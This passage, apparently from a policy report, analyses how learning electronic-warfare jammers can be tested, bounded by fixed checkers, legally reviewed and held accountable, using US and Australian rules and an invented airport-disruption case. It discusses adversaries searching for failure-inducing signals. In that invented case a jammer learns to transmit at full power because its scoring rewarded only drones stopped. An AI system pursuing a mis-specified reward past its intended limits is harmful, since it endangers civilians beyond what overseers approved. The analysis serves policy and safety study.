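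Learning makes such loops harder to predict because engineers no longer set the value of k. Liu and colleagues' simulated radar learned to avoid a jammer within seconds, but the jammer followed a fixed rule. When both sides learn, each keeps changing the behaviour that the other is trying to predict. They may settle into a harmless pattern or keep adapting to each other, and engineers cannot tell which by testing either system alone. Between enemies, such a loop could increase jamming on a border before either side's commanders had decided to escalate. These are calculations and possibilities, not records of military incidents.

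### Why learning systems rarely appear in the public record

The public evidence on the incidents above does not point to any system that learned in use. Jarrett's gun followed fixed rules after a crew had switched it to automatic. People directed the defence around Atlantic Conveyor. The drones that crashed in Finland had lost satellite signals to jamming, which is an old technique.

The word "autonomous" in an incident report does not show what kind of system was involved. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the most widely accepted definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines. Phalanx in automatic mode easily fits that definition, though it does not learn. News reports can also exaggerate what a system did. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* did so when it reported that the drones in the July 2026 test of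 DiSCO and Hivemind had neutralised threats by themselves.

Learning systems may be missing from the record because militaries have fielded so few of them, or because the systems cause little harm. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which. The Navy's history of Jarrett describes the missile attack of 25 February but leaves out the rounds that hit Missouri. Brooks found that a secret paper for Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, described a faultless defence and placed a frigate between Hermes and the missiles, although witnesses did not see the frigate there. Files have been withheld even on ships that sank in front of hundreds of witnesses. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* shows that some witness statements on Atlantic Conveyor are still closed, although visitors can read the inquiry's submission. The fleet commander's conclusions on the loss of HMS Sheffield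 stayed classified until 2017, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*.

Interference leaves much less evidence, and a crash can destroy what there is. A pilot who loses a satellite signal may never learn whose jammer caused it. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that when a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, too little of it survived for prosecutors to establish where it had come from. They found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia and closed the case without establishing who was responsible. The same problem affects liability for such harms.

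If few cases of harm become public, the absence of public cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. As a rough illustration, suppose forces have used learning systems 1,000 times and caused harm in 1% of those uses. If every case became public, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so having no public cases would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. If only one case in twenty became public, the chance of seeing none would be about 61%, even though the systems had caused harm about ten times.

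## Testing and limiting a system that changes in use

Because few incidents become public, most evidence that an electronic defence is safe has to come from tests. Testing works well for the ALE-47 decoy dispenser because its rules stay the same until somebody loads a new file. A system that learns in the field may differ in flight from the version that testers examined.

### What an acceptance test assumes

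A buyer starts with written requirements, for instance that a jammer must respond to a certain radar within two seconds and never transmit on a distress frequency. Testers feed the jammer known signals, compare its responses with the requirements and record the software version. If the jammer passes, the manufacturer delivers copies of that version. The test result applies to all of them because the software does not change after delivery.

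Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe learning in use as drift inside the system. Their framework comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. They warn that many established test procedures can fall short because engineers developed them for deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Dividing the work among specialists adds to the problem, because a security team may look only for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks the machinery, and neither tests whether a slightly altered signal makes the model malfunction.

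In The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), an author whose company develops cognitive electronic warfare systems argues that buyers cannot specify them in the usual way because their behaviour changes with every deployment. This is true of requirements that prescribe the exact response to each signal, but a requirement never to transmit on a distress frequency still makes sense however much the jammer learns.

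### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a jammer goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a system fails in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 4.9%. Testers who get that result can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so 3,000 such trials would support a rate below about 0.1%. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

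An error rate just under 1% may still be too high. A jammer that responds to 1,000 signals a day could make nearly ten mistakes daily, and that would still be consistent with the test result. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 runs against one simulated radar in one setting may add little after the first few. The result does not cover a different receiver, a more crowded coastline or an enemy who has changed tactics.

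Test results cover only the version of the system that the testers used. Kapusta and colleagues note that a tiny change in a neural network's input can change its output drastically, and that there is usually no theory to guarantee its behaviour. There is no better guarantee when the network's weights change slightly. Trials of the old version still provide some evidence about the new one, but nobody has a general formula for how much.

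Testing a new version from scratch takes ten hours if it needs 300 two-minute trials. If the jammer updates its model every hour, it will have produced ten newer versions by the time the test ends. A hundred simulators running in parallel could finish the test in six minutes, but testing repeatedly creates a statistical problem.

| True failure rate of a version | Chance that it passes 300 trials without a failure |
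|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A version with a 1% failure rate will rarely pass the test. But if a learning system produces twenty such versions and each is tested separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Testers therefore have to count the versions they reject and require more trials as that number grows. The test also often rejects good versions, since one with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails nearly four times out of five.

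### Recorded signals and opponents that adapt

The cheapest way to run so many trials is to play recorded signals into the receiver or a simulation of it. Every version gets the same input, so engineers can see whether an update has broken something that used to work. This method doesn't restrict what the system may learn. Developers must keep some recordings hidden, or the system may train on the test signals and pass by having memorised them. Even a hidden set becomes less useful with repeated testing, because developers learn a little about its contents from each result.

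Recordings are good for testing identification but poor for testing countermeasures, because a recorded radar doesn't react when the system jams it. A real radar may change frequency, hand over to another radar or behave as if it has lost track. To test how the system chooses countermeasures, engineers need a simulated opponent that reacts.

Such an opponent can also search for weaknesses. Suppose one in 10,000 possible signals makes the system jam the wrong emitter. A test with 300 random signals has a 3% chance of including one. A program that repeatedly adjusts its signal to confuse the system more may find one much sooner, and an enemy could then send that signal every time. The failure rate on random signals is therefore a poor predictor of the failure rate against a capable enemy.

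Few published studies model these opponents well. The 2025 survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* notes that most studies assume overly simple jammers, which play a static game or interact for a single round. A single round cannot show whether false feedback would corrupt a system's learning, because an enemy needs many encounters to corrupt it. Liu and colleagues simulated jammers over many rounds, but those jammers never changed their rules.

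A test with a good adaptive opponent produces a list of weaknesses to fix. If the opponent finds none, engineers know only that this opponent failed in the time it had. The test itself does little to reduce the system's adaptability, though fixing a weakness by removing a response may reduce it.

### Freezing the model during missions

An air force can freeze the model before take-off so that the version in use is the one that passed testing. Freezing it also prevents an enemy from corrupting it with false feedback during the mission.

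The disadvantage of freezing a system is greatest when an aircraft meets a new radar. The system can search among the responses it already has, but if none works on the first pass, it cannot learn a better one for later passes. A frozen system's performance can also decline. Kapusta and colleagues list worn sensors and changed inputs as sources of drift, so a frozen model can become less accurate even if its software stays the same.

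A new model can also run beside the frozen one without controlling the transmitter. It receives the same signals and logs what it would have done. Engineers can test it in real conditions at almost no risk. They cannot learn how the enemy would have reacted to the new model, though, because the enemy saw only the frozen model's response.

Another compromise is bounded learning, in which the system may adjust a few settings within a range that engineers have tested. Three settings with five values each give 125 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times takes 37,500 trials, which a bank of simulators can manage. Ten settings with five values each would take nearly 3 billion trials. Bounded learning is therefore testable mainly when the bounds are tight, but tight bounds exclude many of the unusual responses that would make learning worthwhile against a new radar.

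### Retesting before an update spreads

Kapusta and colleagues treat approval as something developers have to maintain by monitoring the system in use, controlling which version each unit has, and retesting at regular intervals and after major changes. They count retraining a model as a common modification that needs this control.

A fleet of jamming aircraft could bring back recordings, and engineers on the ground could use them to train one new version and run it through all the earlier tests. They would load it onto two aircraft before the rest, but a short trial catches only gross faults. If each of the two aircraft has ten encounters in a day and nothing goes wrong, those 20 trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14%.

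A system needs more testing if each aircraft learns separately. Twenty aircraft would become twenty versions, and at 300 trials each, engineers would need to run 6,000. If the aircraft pool their data, engineers have only one version to test, but any fault they miss will reach all twenty aircraft.

Retesting also puts people back into a cycle that field learning was supposed to shorten. The US Air Force aims to finish reprogramming within three hours of receiving intelligence, and a learned update that waits for a ground test may be no faster. The learned update might still save the weeks analysts can spend identifying a new signal.

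### A fixed checker

Engineers can also leave the learning system free to propose anything and put a separate, unchanging program between it and the transmitter. The checker lets a transmission through only if

- its frequency is not on the protected list,
- the aircraft is inside the permitted area,
- the power is below a set limit, and
- the jammer has not already transmitted for longer than the permitted time.

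Each of the four rules gives a yes or no, so there are 16 possible combinations, and only one allows the transmission. Engineers can test all 16, along with values just above and below each limit. They do not need to estimate a failure rate for logic this simple, and the results stay valid after the learning system changes.

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a deterministic layer of this kind that checks every proposed action against geofences (boundaries on a map), human authorisation, safety policies and rules of engagement, whichever part of the system proposed it. The article is a manufacturer's account of a design and gives no test results. Rules of engagement are much harder to check than a frequency because they may depend on whether an emitter is hostile. If the layer relies on the learned classifier to decide this, the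 classifier's mistakes will also make the check wrong.

Even the simple rules depend on measurements. If false navigation signals shift a drone's calculated position 20 km from its true one, the checker may let it jam beside an airport. Engineers can make the checker block transmission whenever the position is doubtful, but an enemy could then stop the jamming by disrupting satellite navigation. Amplifiers also leak some energy into neighbouring frequencies, so the checker should measure the antenna's actual output as well as the software's commands. A checker on one drone also cannot account for nine others transmitting at their limits nearby.

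The checker makes the system less adaptable when it blocks the response that would work. An enemy who discovers the protected list could run his radar on one of its frequencies, and the jammer would stay silent even with a missile on the way. A commander could carry a second, shorter list for heavy fighting, but a person should decide when to switch lists, because the checker would no longer limit the learning system if that system could choose the list.

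### Whether a self-altering weapon can pass legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". In a November 2026 draft on defining autonomous weapons, Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that alters itself in use cannot pass this review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

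Lundgren and Wood make the argument in passing, while objecting to a definition that Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states to reach a goal, and it may also be able to change its transition rules, the rules for moving between states. Lundgren and Wood reply that no one could ensure such a weapon would stay lawful, so it would fail under Article 36. They add that its unpredictability would violate Article 51, which forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. They conclude that a definition that makes every autonomous weapon illegal decides the debate in advance.

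The passage Lundgren and Wood quote may not fully support their argument, because it treats changing internal states as essential but changing the rules as optional. A dispenser that counts its remaining flares changes an internal state, and no lawyer would object to that. Their argument has force only against weapons that rewrite their own rules, and even these they call "fundamentally illegal" in one place and only likely to be illegal in another.

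Lundgren and Wood criticise as too narrow a definition of an autonomous weapon that covers only physical force, which would exclude jammers. They count electronic warfare among the things such a weapon may do, and observe that much jamming is hard to confine to military objects. Their argument could therefore apply to a jammer, depending on what the jammer learns.

Suppose a person or a fixed rule has designated a radar as a target, and the jammer learns only which waveform disrupts it best. A fixed checker limits the frequency, place, power and duration of the jamming. A lawyer can't predict the waveform but can assume the worst one that the checker allows, and ask whether transmitting it would be lawful. If it would be, learning within those limits can't make the jammer's use unlawful. The review then covers the limits and doesn't have to be repeated for every update. This seems a good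 answer to both articles, provided that the checker works and covers every effect that matters legally.

This answer is weaker if the jammer also learns which emitters are hostile. In the worst case, it would then jam every emitter in range at full permitted power. A lawyer might accept that in the open ocean, far from shipping, but is unlikely to accept it beside a city with a hospital and an airport. Near the city, the review would need evidence of how the classifier will behave after it has learned, which testers cannot supply. Lundgren and Wood's argument therefore looks sound for unrestricted learning about targets, but it does not apply to tightly bounded learning about waveforms.

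### The US Army's broad statement of need

Lawyers and testers look for something fixed to examine, but the US Army has made its requirements looser. In February 2026 it asked industry for ideas on electronic warfare through a "characteristics of need" document, which describes problems without prescribing equipment. Breaking Defense's *Army issues broad appeal to industry for electromagnetic spectrum solutions* (2026) lists the document's four areas as jamming attacks, sensing and locating emitters, protecting friendly signals, and a common software base for all three. The Army also asked for qualities such as resilience, adaptability and security.

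The Army had good reason to try something new, because it had fielded only one jammer, a backpack, through a formal procurement programme while electronic warfare in Ukraine was changing within days or hours. According to a January memo described in Defense News' *US Army revamping its electronic warfare acquisition system* (2026), fragmented buying was keeping the Army from using AI to make quick decisions. The memo called for continuous delivery of new capabilities. The Army expects the new document to replace dozens of separate requirements and reduce the risk of delivering equipment that is already obsolete (Marino, *From Reform To Results*, 2026). Joseph Welch, who is in charge of the portfolio, said that being "hyper specific" would make the Army miss what existing products could do (Breaking Defense, *Army's new, flexible approach to EW could lead to programmatic changes*, 2026).

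A broad statement helps the Army decide what to buy, but a jammer cannot pass or fail a test of "adaptability", so someone still has to specify how often it may disrupt a friendly radio and under what conditions. The new approach postpones that work until the Army has seen the product, which is reasonable if the work is done before soldiers depend on the equipment.

The first production contracts have not tested this because they are for sensors, which can mislead soldiers when they make mistakes but do not jam anything. DefenseScoop's *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts* (2026) reports that in September the Army announced contracts worth nearly $196 million for two sensors, the MOTH spectrum analyser and the AI-driven Dragonfly, which a drone will carry.

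### The counter-drone memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 dealt with the approval process itself. It applies to counter-drone systems, many of which are jammers, and its main instruction is that officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Its other provisions, as ExecutiveGov and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* set them out, include the following:

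- Officials must use relevant test results and approvals from other parts of the government.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues.
- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- An official who rejects a request must give signed reasons, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

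A counter-drone task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo does not change the rules on operating these systems or authorise anyone to compromise public safety. A corrected copy dated 5 November changed which lawyers handle completed reviews. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports no change to the rules on speed and quotes an instruction to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

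Reusing evidence makes sense for a frozen system. If the Army has run 300 clean trials, the Navy learns little by repeating them with the same version in the same conditions. It learns more from 300 trials at sea, where its receivers and the surrounding signals differ. The memo partly allows for this, since it forbids a repeat safety review only when the "system, configuration and use case" are the same and no material change has created a new risk.

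The published summaries do not make clear whether "configuration" includes a jammer's learned model. If it does, every update could trigger a new review; otherwise, approval carries over to a model that nobody has tested. A workable rule might treat the configuration as unchanged as long as the model stays within tested bounds and nobody alters the checker. The ten-day legal review needs a rule like this too, because a jammer that updates every hour would go through 240 versions during that time.

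### Whether delay is a risk like any other

Advocates of speed can point to a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which, according to The Strategist, about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The Strategist argues that better electronic warfare could have prevented this. The exercise does not show that a learning jammer would have done so, but the units clearly suffered from having no working defence. Some of the delay also protects nobody. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States and its territories, some of which contradicted one another.

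In a hypothetical case, the harm from delaying a new jammer can be compared with the harm from a fault in it. Fifty bases each have a 2% chance per week of a damaging drone attack, and the jammer would halve that chance. There is a 10% chance that the jammer has a fault, which would disrupt a nearby airport once for every base that uses it. Either twelve weeks of testing or four weeks of use at a few bases would find the fault.

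| Plan | Extra drone attacks | Airport disruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for 12 weeks, then use at all 50 bases | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Use at all 50 bases immediately | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Use at 5 bases, then at the other 45 after 4 weeks | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

These are expected numbers. They treat an attack and a disruption as equally bad and leave out the time needed to repair a fault. With these figures, waiting for the full test is the worst plan, and a limited interim approval is much better than either extreme. But that advantage depends on the fault appearing at one or more of the five bases. If it would appear at only one base in fifty during the first month, the chance of seeing it at any of the five would be about 10%.

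The table also does not show that the base commander gains from early use while the airport's passengers bear much of the risk. A drone whose control link is jammed may drift into another country and crash, so the jamming is reversible, as The Strategist calls it, only in its effect on the signal. Automatic responses also make the most mistakes where there are many harmless signals and few hostile ones, as there are around US bases in peacetime. Federal agencies agreed in November to counter drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). They recognised the conflict between those aims, but somebody still has to decide how much interference is acceptable at each site.

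The memo makes it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. An official who refuses must send the task force a signed explanation, while the published provisions list no similar duty for one who approves. An official with doubts about thin test evidence may decide that refusing isn't worth the trouble. Requiring a signed statement of the remaining risk with each approval would reduce this imbalance somewhat without adding much delay. The inspector general opened an evaluation in April of how far the services had followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems, but that was five months before the memo (DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026)).

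Time-limited approval may suit a learning jammer better than permanent approval, since Kapusta and colleagues want confidence in a system to depend on continued monitoring and retesting. But a fixed expiry date works poorly when the model can change every hour. The approval could instead expire once the model has learned from a set number of encounters, or as soon as it moves outside the range that engineers tested.

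## Who is accountable for an automatic countermeasure

Suppose a US base in an allied country uses an autonomous jammer against drones. The base is near a war and 30 km from a civilian airport. One night the jammer detects a drone, correctly identifies it as hostile and blocks its satellite navigation. The drone crashes in an empty field. The jamming also reaches an airliner that is relying on satellite navigation to land in cloud. The pilots lose track of their position, climb away and land safely twenty minutes later.

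In this invented case, the jammer can disrupt aircraft receivers up to 40 km away at full power. At a quarter of that power, its range halves to 20 km, too short to reach the airliner. The official who approved the jammer made quarter power a condition of using it near airports, but the base commander raised the limit to full power after two drone raids. The jammer had learned during use that more power stops more drones, so it was transmitting at full power.

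### What each person knew and controlled

| | Knew, or could have found out | Controlled | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That a drone was coming | A stop button, for about 12 seconds | Recording of the display, training file |
| Commander | Where the airport was, and perhaps the quarter-power condition | When automatic mode was on, and the power limit | Order raising the limit, receipt for the approval and its conditions |
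| Approving official | The test results and the planned location | Whether to approve, for how long and on what conditions | Signed approval with its reasons and evidence |
| Developer | The 40 km range, and what the jammer's scoring rewarded | The scoring, the built-in limits and the display | Test reports, design notes, warnings to the buyer |
| The two governments | Flight schedules and the jammer's location | Airspace closures, warnings to pilots, rules for approval | Agreements with each other, notices to pilots |

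The operator is the easiest person to blame but had the least chance to prevent the disruption. The display showed a real drone and a jammer that was stopping it, but not the airliner. Bode and Watts criticised this kind of nominal supervision. The operator would be much harder to defend if air traffic controllers had telephoned to report interference and the jammer had stayed on for another ten minutes.

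The commander raised the power, which let the jamming reach the airliner. If he had signed for a one-page list of limits, he deliberately overrode one of them. If the limit was in an annex that headquarters never sent out, more of the fault lies with whoever failed to send it. He had a reason to raise the power, since a third raid might have killed people on the base. But he could have asked the airport to suspend landings for the night, or at least warned it that satellite navigation might fail.

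The approving official set the quarter-power limit on paper, where a commander under attack could ignore it, whereas a fixed checker inside the jammer would have enforced it. Officials are under pressure to leave such limits out. Vincent quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's corrected counter-drone memo as promising that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones, and a power limit near an airport is such a restriction. The memo also gives each approval hurdle a named owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A named official can therefore be held accountable for a delay, and it would be reasonable to also record the name of whoever accepted the risk to the airport.

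The developer's engineers scored the jammer on how many drones it stopped and gave it no penalty for disrupting aircraft. They could have predicted that it would learn to use all the power available. They also left aircraft off the display, although airliners broadcast their positions and a cheap receiver can pick up the broadcasts. If they had warned the buyer about both choices in writing and the official had still approved the jammer, much of the responsibility would have passed to that official.

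Any one of these people could probably have prevented the disruption, so each can blame the others. An inquiry could list the contributory factors, as the British board on the Tornado shooting did, and also name the person who could have changed each one. It does not have to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

Field learning can make accountability much harder to assign. Suppose the commander had kept to quarter power, but the jammer had learned a new waveform overnight that disrupts aircraft receivers 35 km away even at that power. The operator and commander could not have known. The official approved an earlier version, and the developer never saw the new one. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody seems to have had both the knowledge and the control to prevent the harm. The gap is narrower than it looks, since somebody decided to let the jammer generate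 and use untested waveforms near an airport. That person could have foreseen that some new waveform might reach too far, even if not this particular one.

### Records that let investigators repeat the decision

To find out why the jammer transmitted as it did, investigators would need to rerun the model as it was at the time, with the same received signal, jammer position, limits and any random numbers it used in choosing. They could then change one thing at a time. If they lower the power limit and the model still stops the drone, the commander gained nothing by raising the limit. If they remove the drone from the recording and the model still transmits, the classifier was also at fault.

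Saving a 50-megabyte model that changes every hour takes only 1.2 gigabytes a day. Recording the signals takes far more, because a receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at 4 bytes each, produces 24 gigabytes a minute, or about 35 terabytes a day. If the jammer transmits 50 times a day and saves only the minute around each transmission, a day's recordings total 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive.

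Designers have to plan for this storage, and buyers have to make sure they own the data on it. The RAND researchers found that some contracts left such data with the manufacturer. Under such a contract, investigators looking into the jammer would have to get the data from the company whose design they were examining.

Investigators would also have to prove that this jammer disrupted the airliner. In a war zone, the interference might come from the enemy or from another friendly unit. The flight recorder would show when the airliner lost its position. If the jammer's log shows that a transmission started in the same second, and the airliner recovered after the transmission ended, the link is fairly strong. Without accurate times in both records, investigators might never get as far as asking who was responsible.

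### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, so adding a stop button would not take the jammer outside it.

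Designers must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the system uses force. This does not require a person to approve each engagement. A commander who decides where, when and at what power the jammer may operate may be exercising enough judgment if he understands what it is likely to do. The system must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. For the jammer, this duty plainly covers the operator and the commander.

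The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. As a result, it can cover one system and exclude another that does the same job. It covers a jammer that drowns out a drone's control link, because the jammer applies non-kinetic force. But a program that takes over the drone by sending false commands through the same link may be excluded as a cyberspace capability.

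A drone that carries only a jammer is harder to classify, because the directive does not define "unarmed". But the directive expressly covers non-kinetic force and has a special rule for it, which would have little purpose if every aircraft without missiles or guns counted as unarmed. The more natural reading is that the policy covers drones that jam but not drones that only listen.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. One exemption covers systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (equipment, not people) and follow a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Another covers operator-supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks.

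| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drone that fires missiles at targets it selects | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous jammer used only against equipment | Yes, if it counts as a weapon system | No, if it meets the non-lethal weapons policy |
| Program that takes over a hostile drone | No, if it is a cyberspace capability | No |
| Unarmed drone that only listens for signals | No | No |

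The exemption removes only the senior review. The jammer still needs trained operators and realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. Lawyers must review its purchase and any planned modification for consistency with domestic and international law, including the law of war. A combatant commander needs specific approval before using it in a way that no exemption covers.

The testing rules also cover later changes, so testers must check that updates have not weakened critical safety features. If the Pentagon's operational test director requires it, each new "operating state" of the system gets extra tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may mean repeating operational tests of the whole system. These rules would be very hard to reconcile with a jammer that rewrites its own model every hour, unless its developer can show that the changes stay within a range testers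 have already examined.

The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document why an exempt system qualifies, before development and again before fielding. In the jammer case, that document could be among the most useful to the inquiry. If its author classed the jammer as non-lethal because radio waves do not injure anyone, and never considered the effect on aircraft, the inquiry would have found a mistake made long before the commander arrived.

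Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns that included accountability. The criticism has some force here because nearly all the directive's duties apply before any harm occurs. The directive repeats the Pentagon's principle that personnel remain responsible for AI, but it does not explain how an inquiry should decide whether the official, the commander or the operator is responsible. Compliance with the directive therefore does little to establish who is to blame. Military justice and accident investigation rules address part of this omission, so people can still face consequences.

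### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that the "compressed" deadline left enough time to analyse the risks, and quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (Gallego, 2026).

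Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the danger of enemy manipulation. He asked what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and who was working to prevent civilian harm. The questions about host countries matter most in the jammer case. If the host government knew about the jammer, its air traffic controllers could have kept airliners on routes and landing aids that do not need satellite navigation, but if it did not know, only the Americans could have prevented the disruption.

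The 90 days ended on 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending on 24 July, and there seems to have been no public report of a new version since. Lundgren and Wood, in their draft of 3 November, still give the 2023 definition as the Pentagon's. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, but the lack of a public report is weak evidence because the Pentagon does not announce every such change.

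In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new doctrine describes a future move from people starting actions to systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

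A revised directive could leave the exemption for jammers unchanged and still make cases involving them harder to investigate, if it dropped the requirement to document why a system qualifies. Dropping it would save a programme very little time and deprive an inquiry of one of its best records.

### Australia's rule on tracing and personal responsibility

Australia's rule sounds stricter. According to The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the Defence department's Responsible AI policy requires an AI system's function, and the link between its inputs and outputs, to be "traceable". It also makes individual officials personally accountable for "the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions". For the jammer, Defence would have to be able to trace how the received signals led to the transmission, and a named official would answer for the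 result.

The May 2026 article in The Strategist argues that a system that learns in the field cannot meet this standard. Its author, whose company works on such systems, points out that even the developers of leading AI models cannot trace an input through billions of parameters to an output. Officials who answer personally for behaviour they cannot predict will sensibly refuse to field the equipment, leaving soldiers to face drones without it. The article argues that accountability should depend on how rigorously people tested the system and how they organised its supervision. It compares this to a soldier's accountability, which already depends on whether his conduct was reasonable and not on results he could not have foreseen.

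The warning about refusals is plausible, because an official gets little credit when a jammer stops a drone raid but could lose a career over an airliner. But the proposed replacement is weakest for the systems it is meant to help. Lundgren and Wood write that weapons able to learn and alter their program in real time "almost certainly cannot" go through the testing that militaries need before fielding them. Once the model changes, earlier test results are out of date, as a trace would be. Supervision cannot make up for this when the operator has 12 seconds and a display that doesn't show the airliner. Accountability based on testing and supervision would therefore still require limits on what the jammer may learn.

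"Traceable" in the quoted wording could also mean that investigators can run the stored model on the stored signal and find out which signal or limit made the difference, even if no one can explain what every parameter does. This is a useful way to trace the input to the output. If Australian officials do demand a full explanation of the network's inner workings, the objection is right and the standard would exclude most neural networks, including frozen ones. The department could resolve much of the dispute by stating which records would satisfy the rule.

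The comparison with a soldier works better as a defence for the official than for the machine. After a mistake, a soldier can explain what he saw, and a court can punish him. A jammer cannot explain its actions or be punished, so the conduct judged for reasonableness has to be that of the people who approved, configured and used it. According to the article, the policy ties accountability to "reasonably anticipated impacts". On that reading, an official would be accountable for approving unlimited learning beside an airport, but not for a freak event.

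The author also warns that Australia will struggle to work with American forces that are abandoning fixed requirements. The US Army has loosened how it describes what it wants to buy, but that does not mean the United States has given up on tracing. The principles in Directive 3000.09 require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and call for auditable methods and data sources. These demands are less strict than Australia's and may be dropped in the revision, but an Australian jammer with good records would meet them too.

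### When jamming counts as an attack

Many of the rules that protect civilians in war apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". A radio signal is not violent in itself, so whether sending one counts as an attack depends on its expected effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or damage or destroy objects. This test also suits jamming well, although no treaty adopts it for that purpose.

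Under this test, jamming that makes a drone crash is an attack, and in the jammer case the drone is a lawful target. Jamming that interrupts a radio conversation usually is not an attack. The dispute is over equipment that stops working without physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts counted a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broader view that disabling an object can be an attack, however it is done. If a receiver finds its satellites again a minute after the jamming ends, the interruption would not count as damage under the narrower test, and it is uncertain whether the jamming would be an attack under the broader one.

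If jamming the drone is an attack, those who plan it must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. They must also call it off if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An airliner's temporary loss of position is not itself one of those harms, but it could lead to a crash that causes them. Suppose a disrupted landing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a crash that kills 150 people. That is 0.0015 expected deaths, which is very little compared with the danger from an armed drone. If the jammer disrupts 20 landings a night for 100 nights, the total rises to 3 expected deaths. The law contains no such formula, but because small risks add up, an official approving a long deployment has to count harms that a commander might reasonably discount on a single night.

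Even if the jamming is not an attack, civilians still have some protection. Article 57 of the protocol requires "constant care" to spare them in all military operations, though it gives less guidance on what that involves than it does for attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directive requires commanders to follow the law of war. At a base in the United States in peacetime, most of this law would not apply, and the jammer's users would be accountable mainly under domestic aviation and radio law.

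The law of war judges a decision by what a person knew or should have known when making it. The commander's decision would have been just as lawful if the airliner had hit a hill instead of landing safely, because his information would have been the same. The public would certainly treat the two cases differently. An air force that investigates only crashes will also miss the safe landings from which it could have learned to lower the power.

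### Harm that outlasts the signal

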